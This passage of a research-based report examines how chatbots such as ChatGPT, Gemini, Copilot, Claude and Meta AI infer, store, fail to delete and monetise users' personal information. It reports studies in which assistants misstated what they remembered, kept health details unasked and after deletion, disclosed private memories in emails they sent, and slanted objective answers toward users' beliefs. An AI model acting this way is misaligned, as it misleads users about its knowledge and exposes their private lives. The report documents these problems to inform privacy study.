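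The researchers then told participants which attribute the comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it. Only 28% of the rewrites stopped a model from inferring the attribute. The successful ones usually changed or removed the clue itself. One participant replaced "MBA" with "my degree", which hid the type of degree. Another deleted "career-wise" but kept "MBA", so the degree was still visible. Paraphrasing was the most common approach but the least effective, while vaguer wording and deletion worked more often. ChatGPT's rewrites succeeded for 50% of the comments, but asking it to hide a detail means sending that detail to OpenAI.

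Users cannot rely on a chatbot to tell them what it has learned about them. In *Personalization in Practice*, a field study by Angelina Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, participants asked their own chatbots whether they knew the user's name. Among people who had entered their name in ChatGPT's settings, 39% were told that it did not know their name.

Monteiro and colleagues had 18 ChatGPT users explore their own chat histories with a tool called the Reflective Layer and rate 215 inferences, each linked to the messages behind it. The participants were more curious than distressed, although earlier research had treated such inferences mainly as a threat. On five-point scales, they averaged 4.33 for feeling interested and 1.67 for feeling upset. They considered 77% of the inferences accurate, and one participant compared the tool to a journal.

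Fourteen of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One woman read that she might be socially isolated and said, "Oh, my God, it knows." Comfort averaged 1.74 out of 5 for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 4.82 for the 82 that they found neither intrusive nor surprising.

People who cannot tell what their words reveal are likely to be surprised when they find out, and in the Reflective Layer study surprise went with discomfort. Participants in that study found most of the inferences unsurprising, which explains why their average discomfort was low. The setting probably helped too, since they were exploring their own history in a tool that kept the results private. Angelina Wang and colleagues found less enthusiasm among people who saw personalisation at work in their own accounts. Partway through the study, 91% of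 the ChatGPT users said they would keep using its memory, but by the end only 26% wanted to leave personalisation on.

### Whether inference is harmful in itself

One view is that an inference does no harm until somebody uses it. This fits the finding that Reflective Layer participants preferred the platform to advertisers, which several explained by saying they had chosen to deal with the platform. If an inference shapes one reply and disappears when the conversation ends, no person learns anything from it. Good help also requires some inference. For example, a useful draft of the sick-leave email depends on recognising that the sender wants to seem reliable.

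Of the 18 participants, 17 identified at least one accurate inference that they felt went too far, no matter who might use it. One used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember family or emotional matters. Another felt that an inference about gender identity, drawn from a question about legal records, was a violation in the current political climate. Wrong inferences bothered people too. In one case, the software treated a detail in a job advertisement as a fact about the applicant who had pasted it in.

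These participants were reacting to a written list, however, which is already a profile that someone could store, sell or leak. Activations that exist only while a model writes a reply are less threatening, but a language model makes inferences and uses them at the same time. In the experiments by Yan and colleagues, the difference in activations that tracked the cues also changed the film list. Most of the harm probably does come from use, but use can begin with the next reply, before the user can object. If the company keeps the conversation, it can also draw new inferences later, with a better model and for purposes such as advertising.

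### The double bind

A chatbot that ignored demographics to avoid any harm from using demographic inferences would serve some people badly. In spring 2025, Angelina Wang and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people in the United States, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. They also had 800 people put standard questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. In the survey, Black respondents and women worried more than White respondents and men about both stereotyped and generic answers.

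People from marginalised groups risk being stereotyped if they turn personalisation on, and get answers designed around the majority if they turn it off. Researchers call this the personalisation double bind, adapting an idea from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji.

The chatbots failed both by ignoring differences between users and by treating men and women differently. Asked about cuisines, ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people and Ethiopian food to four. It recommended Grindr, a dating app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men. Gemini suggested different credit cards and neighbourhoods to men and women, with preliminary evidence that men saw cards with slightly higher fees and neighbourhoods with slightly higher incomes. US law restricts this kind of targeting in advertisements for credit and housing, but it is unclear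 how the law applies to a chatbot's advice.

Most other differences between groups were small, and much smaller than laboratory tests suggest. When the researchers added a line such as "Keep in mind that I am Black" to a request for films, an OpenAI model recommended *Black Panther* to every simulated Black user and 6% of simulated White users. Among the 400 real ChatGPT users, half of them Black, one person received that recommendation. The experiments with templated conversations show that strong cues can change a model's recommendations, but they probably exaggerate the effect in most people's accounts.

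The right amount of personalisation also depends on the task. In the survey, 66% wanted a personalised answer about what to make for dinner, but only 21% wanted one about Python code. Yan and colleagues point out that film recommendations suited to a child may protect the child, and that suppressing the age signal could remove both this protection and the stereotypes.

Letting users say which facts matter for a request would replace the guess with explicit information. It would also leave most of the work to the people generic answers serve worst, who would have to tell the company their race or sexuality to get an equally useful reply. Gemma's handling of gender suggests that even then, the model might not rely on what they say.

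## ChatGPT's memory: what assistants store without being asked

Most of what a chatbot infers while writing a reply disappears when the conversation ends, but memory carries some of it into later conversations. If someone mentions in March that they have started treatment for depression, a chatbot with memory can use this in June, when they ask for help planning a holiday. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude all have memory, and it is on by default.

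### How a remark becomes a memory

Memory adds notes about the user to the text the language model receives before each reply, without changing the model itself. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), many assistants simply place these notes among the instructions the model receives before the user's first message.

ChatGPT's memory has changed twice since it appeared in April 2024, according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of the latest version. At first, the model added short statements about the user to a list of saved memories during conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which goes through past chats and selects information to carry forward. The whole system is now based on an improved form of dreaming. Users see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and some can switch back to the old list.

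ChatGPT judges which remembered information is relevant to each reply. It can draw on saved memories, past chats, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*.

The best evidence of what ChatGPT saves comes from the old list of saved memories, because researchers could see each entry and the message that prompted it. To add an entry, the model called an internal tool named "bio" with the sentence to store, and the data that users could download from OpenAI recorded these calls.

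### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 regular ChatGPT users, most of them in Europe and the United States. The participants got their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI under the GDPR's right of access and gave them to the researchers. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of them.

Users appeared to have asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something in only 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT made the other 96% of the entries unasked. The researchers found requests by searching the users' messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". This search would miss a request such as "from now on, call me Sam", and the terms they list are all English, although 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. But it would have had to miss a great many requests to change the overall result. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in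 *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, searched for requests in four languages, allowed for misspellings, and still found that 95.36% of 7,051 memories were unprompted.

OpenAI's rules allowed ChatGPT to save details unasked if they might be useful later, but OpenAI also said that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, label the entries using the GDPR's definitions. It labelled 28% of them as containing personal data and 7% as containing special category data, most often about health. Even if all 84 requests had concerned sensitive matters, ChatGPT would have saved 67 of the 151 sensitive entries unasked.

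Those labels are not very reliable. In a check of 100 entries, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on average, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. A modest rate of mislabelling can considerably change the measured size of a category that makes up only 7% of the entries.

The researchers also found psychological information in 52% of the entries, and GPT-4o agreed with humans on this category 93% of the time. The category is very broad, however. Desires, which the researchers define to cover any preference or goal, account for 73% of the psychological entries. Emotions appeared in 153 entries, about 7% of the total. Some of these are intimate, such as a note that the user "has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family".

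Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what users wrote. The figure means that, on average, 84% of the words in an entry also appeared somewhere in the user's history, which included ChatGPT's own earlier memories. A long history contains most common words, so a false entry could still score well. When the researchers compared each entry only with the message that prompted it, the overlap was 47%.

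In their other, more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support. One person asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". The guess is reasonable, but the user might have been choosing music for a friend. Some unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o could not see.

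### Health questions that outlast the conversation

Zaman and Hoque studied 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who donated their ChatGPT histories for research. Doctors are scarce or expensive for many people in these countries, and some use chatbots instead. The researchers used an open model, Llama 3.3, to classify 179,057 conversations and found personal health information in about 21% of them. About two-thirds of those conversations contained only general details, such as diet, exercise or the user's age. The two highest risk levels, which cover stigmatised conditions, patient numbers and the names of hospitals or doctors, made up 3.62% of all conversations.

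The researchers argue that ChatGPT turned passing questions about symptoms into lasting diagnoses. They give example entries with identifying details replaced. In one, ChatGPT saved that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". This is a symptom rather than a diagnosis, but the entry has no end date, so someone who recovered within a week could still have the cough on file a year later.

The study's counts do not show that this happened often. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory, and 3.6% of both conversations and memories were at the two highest risk levels. The researchers also report health disclosures in 41% of the memories, but the classifier gave 82% of all memories its lowest risk score, which it was supposed to use when there was no personal health data. That leaves about 18% with any health-related risk.

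The examples show how memory gathers scattered details in one place. One entry recorded that the user ran a family farm, was 52 and attended a local rehabilitation programme for severe depression. Without that entry, a relative who opened the account would have had to search through many chats to learn this. In a small town, these facts could identify a person even if no name were given.

OpenAI designed dreaming partly to fix outdated entries. In its example, ChatGPT first stores a trip to Singapore as a plan and later as something the user did in July 2026. Dreaming might also delete the memory of the cough, or at least record it as past. But Zaman and Hoque could no longer find memory entries in the data that users download, so outsiders may not be able to repeat these two studies on the new system. Dreaming also draws on far more conversations than the old list did.

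### More than the memory page shows

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested assistants' memory from the outside, using two invented personas. Each had 83 personal attributes, from a favourite food to a criminal record, with unusual details that an assistant was unlikely to guess. In June and July 2026 they ran about 3,800 sessions on free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. The personas mentioned their details during ordinary tasks, such as drafting an email, without asking the assistant to remember anything.

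The researchers then deleted the chats but kept the assistants' memory, and compared two ways of finding out what it held: reading the memory page shown to the user, and asking the assistant direct questions, such as whether it remembered the user's age.

| Assistant | Attributes on the memory page | Attributes revealed by direct questions | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 31.3 |
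| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 30.1 |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 34.9 |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 0 |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 9.6 |
| Average | 20.7% | 41.9% | 21.2 |

On average, the memory pages showed about half as many attributes as direct questions revealed, a gap of 21.2 percentage points. Gemini and Copilot widen the average gap because they showed none of the attributes. The gap could come from a second, hidden list or from traces of the deleted chats that the companies had not yet removed. In either case, users could not have found the missing information by reading the page. OpenAI acknowledges that its new summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can use.

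The percentages indicate what the assistants do with information they receive, not how much they hold about a typical person, since few people would tell a chatbot about their income, surgery and criminal record within a dozen or so conversations.

After the ordinary chats, no assistant's memory page showed a passport or phone number, but ChatGPT had kept 91% of the health attributes, despite OpenAI's rule against saving such details unasked. Automatic filters can recognise a phone number fairly easily by its format, whereas mentions of a miscarriage or a family estrangement have no fixed format to detect.

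People can also trigger memory by accident. In a second set of accounts, the personas pasted emails and notes that happened to contain phrases such as "remember", then asked for help with the text. Copilot kept 65.1% of the attributes, up from 39.8%, and Claude kept 47.0%, up from 31.3%. Claude also began to store email addresses, phone numbers and legal names.

### What deletion removes

ChatGPT keeps remembered information in several places, so deleting it from one may leave it in another. The table summarises each option, based on OpenAI's help page.

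| What the user does | What changes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | The chat goes | A saved memory created from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using the entry | Mentions in past chats, and logs for up to 30 days |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT brings the subject up less | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI deletes what ChatGPT remembered from past chats within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
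| Turns memory off | ChatGPT stops using memory to personalise replies | Past chats, which it may use again if memory is turned back on |
| Disconnects an app | ChatGPT loses access to the app | Past chats that used its content |

To remove a single fact, a user has to find every place where it appears, including archived chats and uploaded files. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) points out that Gemini lets people delete individual prompts, whereas ChatGPT users have to delete the whole conversation. Someone who wanted to remove one mention of an illness from a long chat about a work project would lose the rest of the chat too.

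To test complete deletion, Jarin and colleagues deleted all chats and saved memories, waited 48 hours and questioned the five assistants again. All five still revealed something. After the ordinary chats, ChatGPT gave the correct detail in 26.7% of its answers to direct questions, compared with 35.0% when the researchers had deleted only the chats. These figures count individual answers, while the earlier table counts attributes. The details included ulcerative colitis and the approval of a work visa, which ChatGPT could hardly have guessed. Replika's rate was 13.4% and Claude's 0.6%. Gemini revealed nothing in reply to direct questions, but it revealed a few details in reply to indirect ones.

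Some of this may be due to delay. OpenAI warns that deletion takes time to have full effect, and 48 hours is much shorter than the 30 days it allows itself for some data. Copilot's results also suggest that deletion can take effect unevenly. Its rate barely moved for ordinary chats (24.8% to 23.8%) but fell from 33.3% to 1.9% for accounts that had pasted in text. Repeating the test after a month would help distinguish slow deletion from failed deletion, but the researchers do not report doing so. Even a delay matters to someone who clears their history before lending out their laptop.

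Deletion is also technically difficult, as *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026) demonstrates on Google's open model Gemma 3. Ramesh gave the model a memory that tracked which exchange each piece of stored data came from, so that a request to delete an exchange could remove exactly the data that came from it. The model then revealed fewer deleted answers than when Ramesh only told it to forget. However, an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never held the exchange. The exchange may already have influenced other data that stayed in memory. ChatGPT's dreaming could have a similar problem, because it combines many conversations into one picture of the user. If a chat about panic attacks has led ChatGPT to remember that the user prefers quiet restaurants, ChatGPT could keep that preference after the user deletes the chat.

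### When memories reach other people

An assistant that acts for its user can disclose what it has stored about them. In tests by Jarin and colleagues, Gemini was the only one of the five assistants that sent emails by itself. They gave it prompts designed to draw out stored information and checked the emails for details that nobody had mentioned in that session. Gemini disclosed the attribute in question 31.9% of the time, and it disclosed 59 of the 83 attributes at least once. The disclosed attributes included a miscarriage, heavy drinking, and the persona's rejection by his family after he came out as gay. Gemini mostly withheld identifiers, which include passport and card numbers, but it did disclose a full legal name and email addresses.

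The researchers were trying to cause a leak, so the 31.9% rate does not apply to everyday emails. It does show that Gemini had no reliable safeguard against including private memories in an email. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found a likely reason in tests of simulated assistants, which fetched sensitive records from storage for tasks that did not need them, even when instructed to respect privacy. The user's privacy then depended on the model not mentioning those records. A safer design would not give them to the model.

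ChatGPT can also use memories in web searches. OpenAI gives the example of adding a remembered location or diet to a search for restaurants. This makes the results more useful, but it may give the search provider information that the user did not type.

### The case for memory

OpenAI's main argument for memory is that it saves people from explaining themselves again. Its announcement shows ChatGPT answering a question about flash equipment for underwater photography. With memory, ChatGPT recommends a part that fits the user's camera instead of giving a general checklist. The company tested whether ChatGPT recalls relevant facts, follows preferences such as a vegetarian diet and keeps up with the passage of time, and reports that dreaming improved ChatGPT's performance.

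These tests give credit for using memory, but they don't check whether ChatGPT leaves out an irrelevant fact without being told to. Pulipaka and colleagues designed a benchmark of 500 made-up cases to test this, among other things, in 18 models. In 200 cases, some of the stored memories had nothing to do with the question, and the median model let them affect its answer in 53%. In another 200, the question called for an objective answer but the memories included the user's beliefs or identity, and the median model slanted its answer towards the user in 97%. The researchers had searched for cases that make models fail, so these rates are far higher than people would meet in ordinary use.

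The other 100 cases needed a memory to answer well. Models' scores on these cases correlated only weakly with their scores on the rest. GPT-5.2 was best at ignoring memories that should not affect the answer, while Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using those that should. This suggests that developers could make assistants more discreet without making them much less helpful. That would matter for privacy, because an irrelevant memory in a reply can expose something personal to anyone who sees the screen.

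The companies also argue that users are in control. ChatGPT users can correct the summary, turn memory off or start a temporary chat, which does not add to memory unless they save it. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes a sources feature that lets users see, edit or delete what ChatGPT used to personalise an answer. This is considerably more control than TikTok offers over its viewing profiles.

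The evidence supports the claim that memory is useful better than the claim that users control it. People can only correct what they can see, and OpenAI says the summary and the list of sources are both incomplete. Users may have to search several places to delete something, and the deletion may not take effect for weeks. They also often get no chance to object when ChatGPT saves something. In their trials, Zaman and Hoque did not always see the "memory updated" notice. Temporary chats work best for people who know in advance that a conversation will be sensitive, but many users are poor at judging what their words reveal.

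### Rewording the question

Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that warns users before they send a message. They trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's memory so that the tool could predict what ChatGPT would save. They also ran these models on all the messages in their dataset that the models could handle, including the many from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. Up to 35% of the resulting entries contained personal data, compared with 28% of the real ones, which suggests that if a system remembered more, a larger share of its entries would contain personal details.

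The tool then proposes a version of the question that does not refer to the user. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 questions, GPT-4o judged that at least 94% of the rewritten versions tied the content less closely to the user. The test was lenient, because a version only had to be more private than the original and could still reveal a lot. A user who asks ten general questions about quitting cannabis still gives OpenAI a good deal of information.

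Human annotators judged that about nine in ten rewritten questions remained useful, but the failures can be severe. One woman described her age, weight, hunger, burning feet and blood sugar reading, and asked whether she might have diabetes. One version of the tool rewrote this as a request to determine whether the "user could have diabetes based on their personal data and symptoms", and left out all the symptoms. The models behind the tool are also too large for an ordinary phone. The researchers ran them on their institute's own servers, so a public version would probably have to send the original message to another company.

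### Hiding details before upload

*MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem with a model small enough to run on the user's device. The researchers work mainly for MemTensor, a Chinese company that develops memory software, and the phone maker Honor. Suppose someone asks an assistant to send scan results to a certain email address. The phone replaces the address with a label such as EMAIL_1 and keeps a private table matching each label to the original text. The cloud service records that the results go to EMAIL_1. When its reply mentions the label, the phone puts the address back without the user noticing.

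The label shows the cloud service what type of information is missing, which helps it answer more accurately. The researchers tested three memory systems with questions about past conversations. One of them, Mem0, answered 68.6% correctly when nothing was hidden and 26.8% when asterisks replaced every sensitive detail. Its accuracy was 63.9% with numbered labels that did not give the type of information, and 67.9% with MemPrivacy's labels. Across all three systems and two sets of conversations, MemPrivacy lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points.

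Users can choose how much to hide. The strictest setting hides anything that identifies them, along with health and financial details and passwords, while the loosest hides only passwords and similar secrets. Ordinary preferences always go to the cloud unhidden, so the company could still infer other things about the user.

The phone also has to recognise a detail before it can hide it. The best version of the model scored 87% for completeness on the researchers' own benchmark of synthetic conversations full of personal information, so some sensitive details would still reach the cloud. On another dataset with fewer personal details, the model scored 95%.

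The accuracy tests asked assistants to recall stored facts, not to give advice that depends on the hidden detail. A chatbot can file an email address under a label without knowing the address, but it needs the number to tell someone whether a blood sugar reading is dangerous. Once the user reveals the reading, the service could then remember it. For such questions, a temporary chat keeps the answer out of ChatGPT's memory, although OpenAI still receives the question.

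## Meta AI and ChatGPT: conversations used to choose advertisements

Meta and OpenAI both use people's conversations with their chatbots to choose advertisements. Meta uses what people tell Meta AI, its assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, whereas OpenAI shows ads in ChatGPT itself. The table shows the position on 6 December 2026, when Zoltan (2026) checked the companies' own pages for *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*

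| | Meta AI | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Where the ads appear | Facebook and Instagram, not in the chat | Below answers, on the Free and Go plans |
| Start | 16 December 2025 | 9 February 2026, as a US test |
| Conversations used | Typed and spoken chats | The current chat, plus past chats and memory if personalisation is on |
| Sensitive topics | Meta does not use them for ads | OpenAI shows no ads near them |
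| Setting to keep chats out | None | Turning off personalisation leaves only the current chat |
| Countries | Most, but not the EU, the UK or South Korea | 89, without personalised ads in the European Economic Area (EEA) or Switzerland |

### From a chat about hiking to an ad for boots

Meta (2025) announced the change on 1 October 2025 and began notifying users six days later, ten weeks before it took effect. In its example, someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for hiking boots. Meta compares the chat to liking a page about hiking or posting a video about it. But people who like a page know they are telling Facebook something, whereas people who ask an assistant a question want an answer. Using the question to choose ads makes it an implicit signal, and often a detailed one. For example, someone who asks which hiking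 boots suit a bad knee reveals a health problem as well as an interest in hiking.

Meta tells users that they are in control and gives four reasons. They can adjust their ad preferences and feeds, which changes what they see but not whether Meta uses their chats. They can choose between voice and text, but Meta uses both. Meta does not use certain sensitive topics for ads. It also combines information only across accounts that a person has linked in its Accounts Center, so chats with the assistant on WhatsApp do not influence ads on Instagram unless the person has added WhatsApp there. Otherwise, people can keep their chats out of advertising only by using Incognito Chat, a mode meant to keep conversations unreadable to Meta, or by not using the assistant.

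A working group of Japan's communications ministry reported in 2026 that Meta uses the Meta AI conversations of people aged 18 and over for advertising. The group had reviewed how four large platforms handle user data (日本時事新聞, *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる*, 2026).

Meta has long used records of what people do on other companies' apps and websites to choose ads. In June 2026 it announced that it would also use these records to personalise Meta AI's replies and people's feeds, as Gangwar reported in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (2026). Users can turn off this personalisation, but Meta still collects the data.

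### How ChatGPT picks an ad

An advertiser gives OpenAI an ad, the web page it links to, hints about the conversations it suits, and a bid. While someone uses ChatGPT, a system separate from the chat model compares the available ads with the subject and apparent purpose of the conversation. If several ads fit, it ranks them by relevance, bid and other factors. OpenAI describes this process in its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*.

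With personalisation on, the system can also use past chats, memories, the person's reactions to earlier ads, and ChatGPT's personalised replies in the current chat. Through those replies, remembered details can affect which ad is chosen. If ChatGPT suggests a hotel with step-free access because it remembers that the user has a wheelchair, the reply contains a clue that the user never typed in that conversation.

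OpenAI shows users the topics it uses to choose their ads and lets them delete this list, though full removal can take 30 days. Users can also stop OpenAI from using past chats and memory to choose ads while keeping the rest of the personalisation. People on the free plan can avoid ads by accepting lower usage limits.

Whether personalisation is on by default seems to depend on the country. Zoltan found it on by default wherever OpenAI offers it, but Pogorelec's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) reported that OpenAI would ask users to opt in first. Both accounts could be right if Pogorelec was describing Europe, where OpenAI had just added advertising to its privacy policy. Cornelißen's *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026) explains that the policy makes consent the legal basis for personalised ads. For ads based on the current chat, location, time of day and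 device, OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interest", which requires no consent. The consent rule has had little practical effect so far because OpenAI does not yet offer personalised ads in the EEA (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

Advertising in ChatGPT has grown quickly. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a US trial for logged-in adults. By late August, ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). When OpenAI extended ads to 89 countries on 21 October, it had more than 100,000 advertisers and 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

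### Three statements about privacy

OpenAI promises that advertisers cannot see people's conversations and that it never sells people's data to advertisers. Neither OpenAI nor Meta has promised to make no commercial use of conversations, though users may take OpenAI's promises to mean that.

OpenAI's documents support the first promise. Advertisers get totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and see only the messages a user chooses to send them through an ad. Meta says it uses the chats itself, and nothing in its notice suggests that advertisers receive them. Both accounts come from the companies themselves.

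Even without seeing a conversation, an advertiser can learn about a person who clicks its ad, because it knows which ad they clicked and what sort of conversation it aimed that ad at. For example, if a sports shop advertises next to chats about running a first marathon, and a visitor who clicked the ad buys shoes, the shop has the customer's name and good reason to think they are training for a marathon.

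The second promise, not to sell data, holds in the usual sense of handing over records for money. However, according to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company shares limited personal data with marketing partners to promote its own products on other sites. Some US state laws classify this as "targeted advertising" or as sharing for "cross-context behavioral advertising" and let people opt out.

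According to an OpenAI help page, these partners, such as social networks, can receive a cookie ID (a code that identifies a browser), an IP address, or a scrambled version of an email address or phone number. They may also learn whether someone has signed up for free ChatGPT or visited a page about an OpenAI product. OpenAI can use this information to show a free user an ad for the Pro plan on another site. It does not share conversations or uploaded files for this purpose. The Keyword reported that marketing cookies are on by default for free users, who can opt out, and that Plus and Enterprise subscribers are exempt.

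The third statement, that the companies make no commercial use of chats, is false for both. Advertisers pay Meta and OpenAI to show ads to the right people, and the companies use conversations to help choose them. A company can earn a great deal this way without showing the conversations to anyone. OpenAI tells marketers in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) that people using ChatGPT explain their goals and constraints instead of typing a few keywords.

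### What advertisers send to OpenAI

When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it stressed that it would not give data to advertisers. On 30 April it updated its US privacy policy to state that it may receive information from advertisers, including what people have bought from them. PPC Land (2026), which covers the advertising business, noted that earlier versions had not mentioned this. In the policy, OpenAI does not name its marketing partners or give a specific period for keeping the advertisers' data.

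Advertisers mainly send this data to measure whether their ads work. When a user clicks an ad, OpenAI adds a code to the address of the page that opens. The advertiser's site can run the OpenAI Pixel, a small piece of software that stores the code and later reports it with any purchase or registration. If the code is missing, OpenAI can try to match the person in other ways, described in its *Conversion Measurement*. The Pixel can also detect contact details that a customer types into a form, scramble them in the browser and send the result. OpenAI made this the default for new Pixels and scheduled it to take effect for existing ones on 17 August 2026, unless the advertiser opted out.

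The scrambling, called hashing, turns an email address into a string of 64 characters that cannot simply be converted back, but the same address always produces the same string. OpenAI holds its users' email addresses, so it can hash them and look for a match. Hashing therefore protects a shopper with a ChatGPT account much less than one whose address OpenAI has never seen.

Advertisers can also send reports from their own servers. OpenAI's *Conversions API*, a guide for developers, lists optional fields for the customer's hashed email address, city, postcode and IP address, and for the amount spent and the items bought.

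It is less clear whether these purchases affect the ads that a person sees later. In June 2026 the same guide, OpenAI's *Conversions API*, stated that the company did not use the data for user-level personalisation. That sentence was gone by August, although advertisers could still exclude a purchase from such use "in future". The removal does not prove that the practice changed. But OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists showing more relevant ads among the company's uses for information from advertisers. OpenAI could do that by learning general patterns, such as which ads sell tents, without using one person's purchases to choose that person's ads.

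Advertisers can also upload lists of customers, identified by email address, phone number or advertising ID. According to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, they can then show ads only to those people, exclude them, or bid up to ten times as much to reach them. OpenAI does not tell the advertiser which people it matched. To target a list, an advertiser needs at least 25,000 matches. This minimum still applies after any exclusions, so an advertiser cannot single out one person by targeting 25,001 people and excluding the rest.

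Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, warned in the *New York Times* that commercial pressure would push the company further into advertising, and compared its course to Facebook's. Events since then partly support her warning. Within about six months, OpenAI went from matching ads to chats and counting clicks to using customer lists and purchase reports. It has kept its promises about conversations and sales, but those promises restrict only the data that leaves the company.

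### Sensitive topics and the proxy problem

Meta does not use the topics of religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to choose ads. OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about sensitive subjects, including personal health, mental health and politics.

Meta promises not to use chats about sensitive topics such as health to show ads, wherever the ads appear. As worded, the promise covers only ads, although Meta also uses chats to choose posts and videos. Someone who talks to Meta AI about depression should not get ads for therapy as a result, but could find more videos about depression in their feed, where other people might see them.

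OpenAI's rule covers where ads appear. If a user asks about insulin on Monday, no ad should appear beside the answer. If they ask about packing for a holiday on Tuesday, ChatGPT can show an ad and, if personalisation is on, may use past chats and memory to choose it. OpenAI does not explain on its help page about ads whether it first removes health details from those chats and memory. In the tests by Jarin and colleagues, ChatGPT's memory kept most of the health details that came up in ordinary tasks. OpenAI does state in its US privacy policy that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people. That may rule out using Monday's question to choose Tuesday's ad, depending on what the company counts as sensitive data and as inferring a characteristic.

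Even a strict rule about sensitive topics leaves a gap, because ordinary topics can indicate sensitive ones. Suppose someone asks Meta AI to help organise a team for a diabetes charity's sponsored walk. They don't mention a diagnosis, so a filter could reasonably classify the chat as fundraising or exercise. But people with diabetes and their relatives are more likely than others to take part. If 10% of users have diabetes, and such a chat is six times as common among them as among everyone else, the odds that this user has it rise from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%. An ad for glucose monitors shown to people who had this chat would reach someone with diabetes four times as often as one shown at random.

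An advertising system could learn from clicks that people who discuss sponsored walks and low-sugar baking often click on ads for glucose monitors, and then show them more of these ads. TikTok's feed similarly learns an interest from watch time without being given a name for it. A company would not have to store the label "diabetic" or intend to infer an illness, so the companies' statements about sensitive topics could all still be true.

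A broader filter would catch more of these cases. Meta could exclude any chat that mentions a disease, which would remove the charity walk but not the baking. Each extension of the filter also removes useful signals about people with no connection to the illness, and almost any subject is weakly related to some sensitive trait. Meta could instead check whether people with diabetes see certain ads more often than other people do, but it would need to know who has diabetes. RAID has the same difficulty with hiding traits in film profiles. A simpler fix is to stop advertisers from using chat-based targeting to sell health products. OpenAI does not go that far. It accepts some health and financial advertisers that meet its criteria, but does not place their ads near sensitive conversations.

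Neither company publishes enough to show how often proxies affect its ads. In the EU, the court rulings on inferred traits could make some of these uses unlawful without explicit consent, even if the inference is wrong.

OpenAI can also receive sensitive information from outside the chat. In Zoltan's test of US telehealth sites, the OpenAI Pixel sent the company the full address of a page about erectile dysfunction. Rules about what people discuss with ChatGPT do not prevent this. The test shows that it happened on at least one site, but not how common it is. The advertiser shares responsibility because it decides where to install the Pixel.

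### The complaint to the FTC

On 30 October 2025, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US non-profit, and 35 other organisations asked the FTC to stop Meta's plan before it took effect. Their *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025) makes two main legal arguments.

The groups rely partly on a 2020 FTC order that requires Meta to assess the privacy risks of each new or modified practice involving users' data, document its safeguards and keep the records for inspection. They argue that using chats for ads is plainly such a practice, since people tell chatbots about their relationships, mental health and politics. They also point out that the order forbids Meta to misrepresent how private users' information is. Meta launched its AI assistants in September 2023 and disclosed that it used conversations to train its models, but did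 not announce any use for advertising until October 2025.

The other argument relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The groups call the plan deceptive because people reasonably expect that a private chat will not be used for advertising unless the company clearly tells them it will be. They call it unfair because it causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The harms they list include discrimination through profiling and fear of speaking freely.

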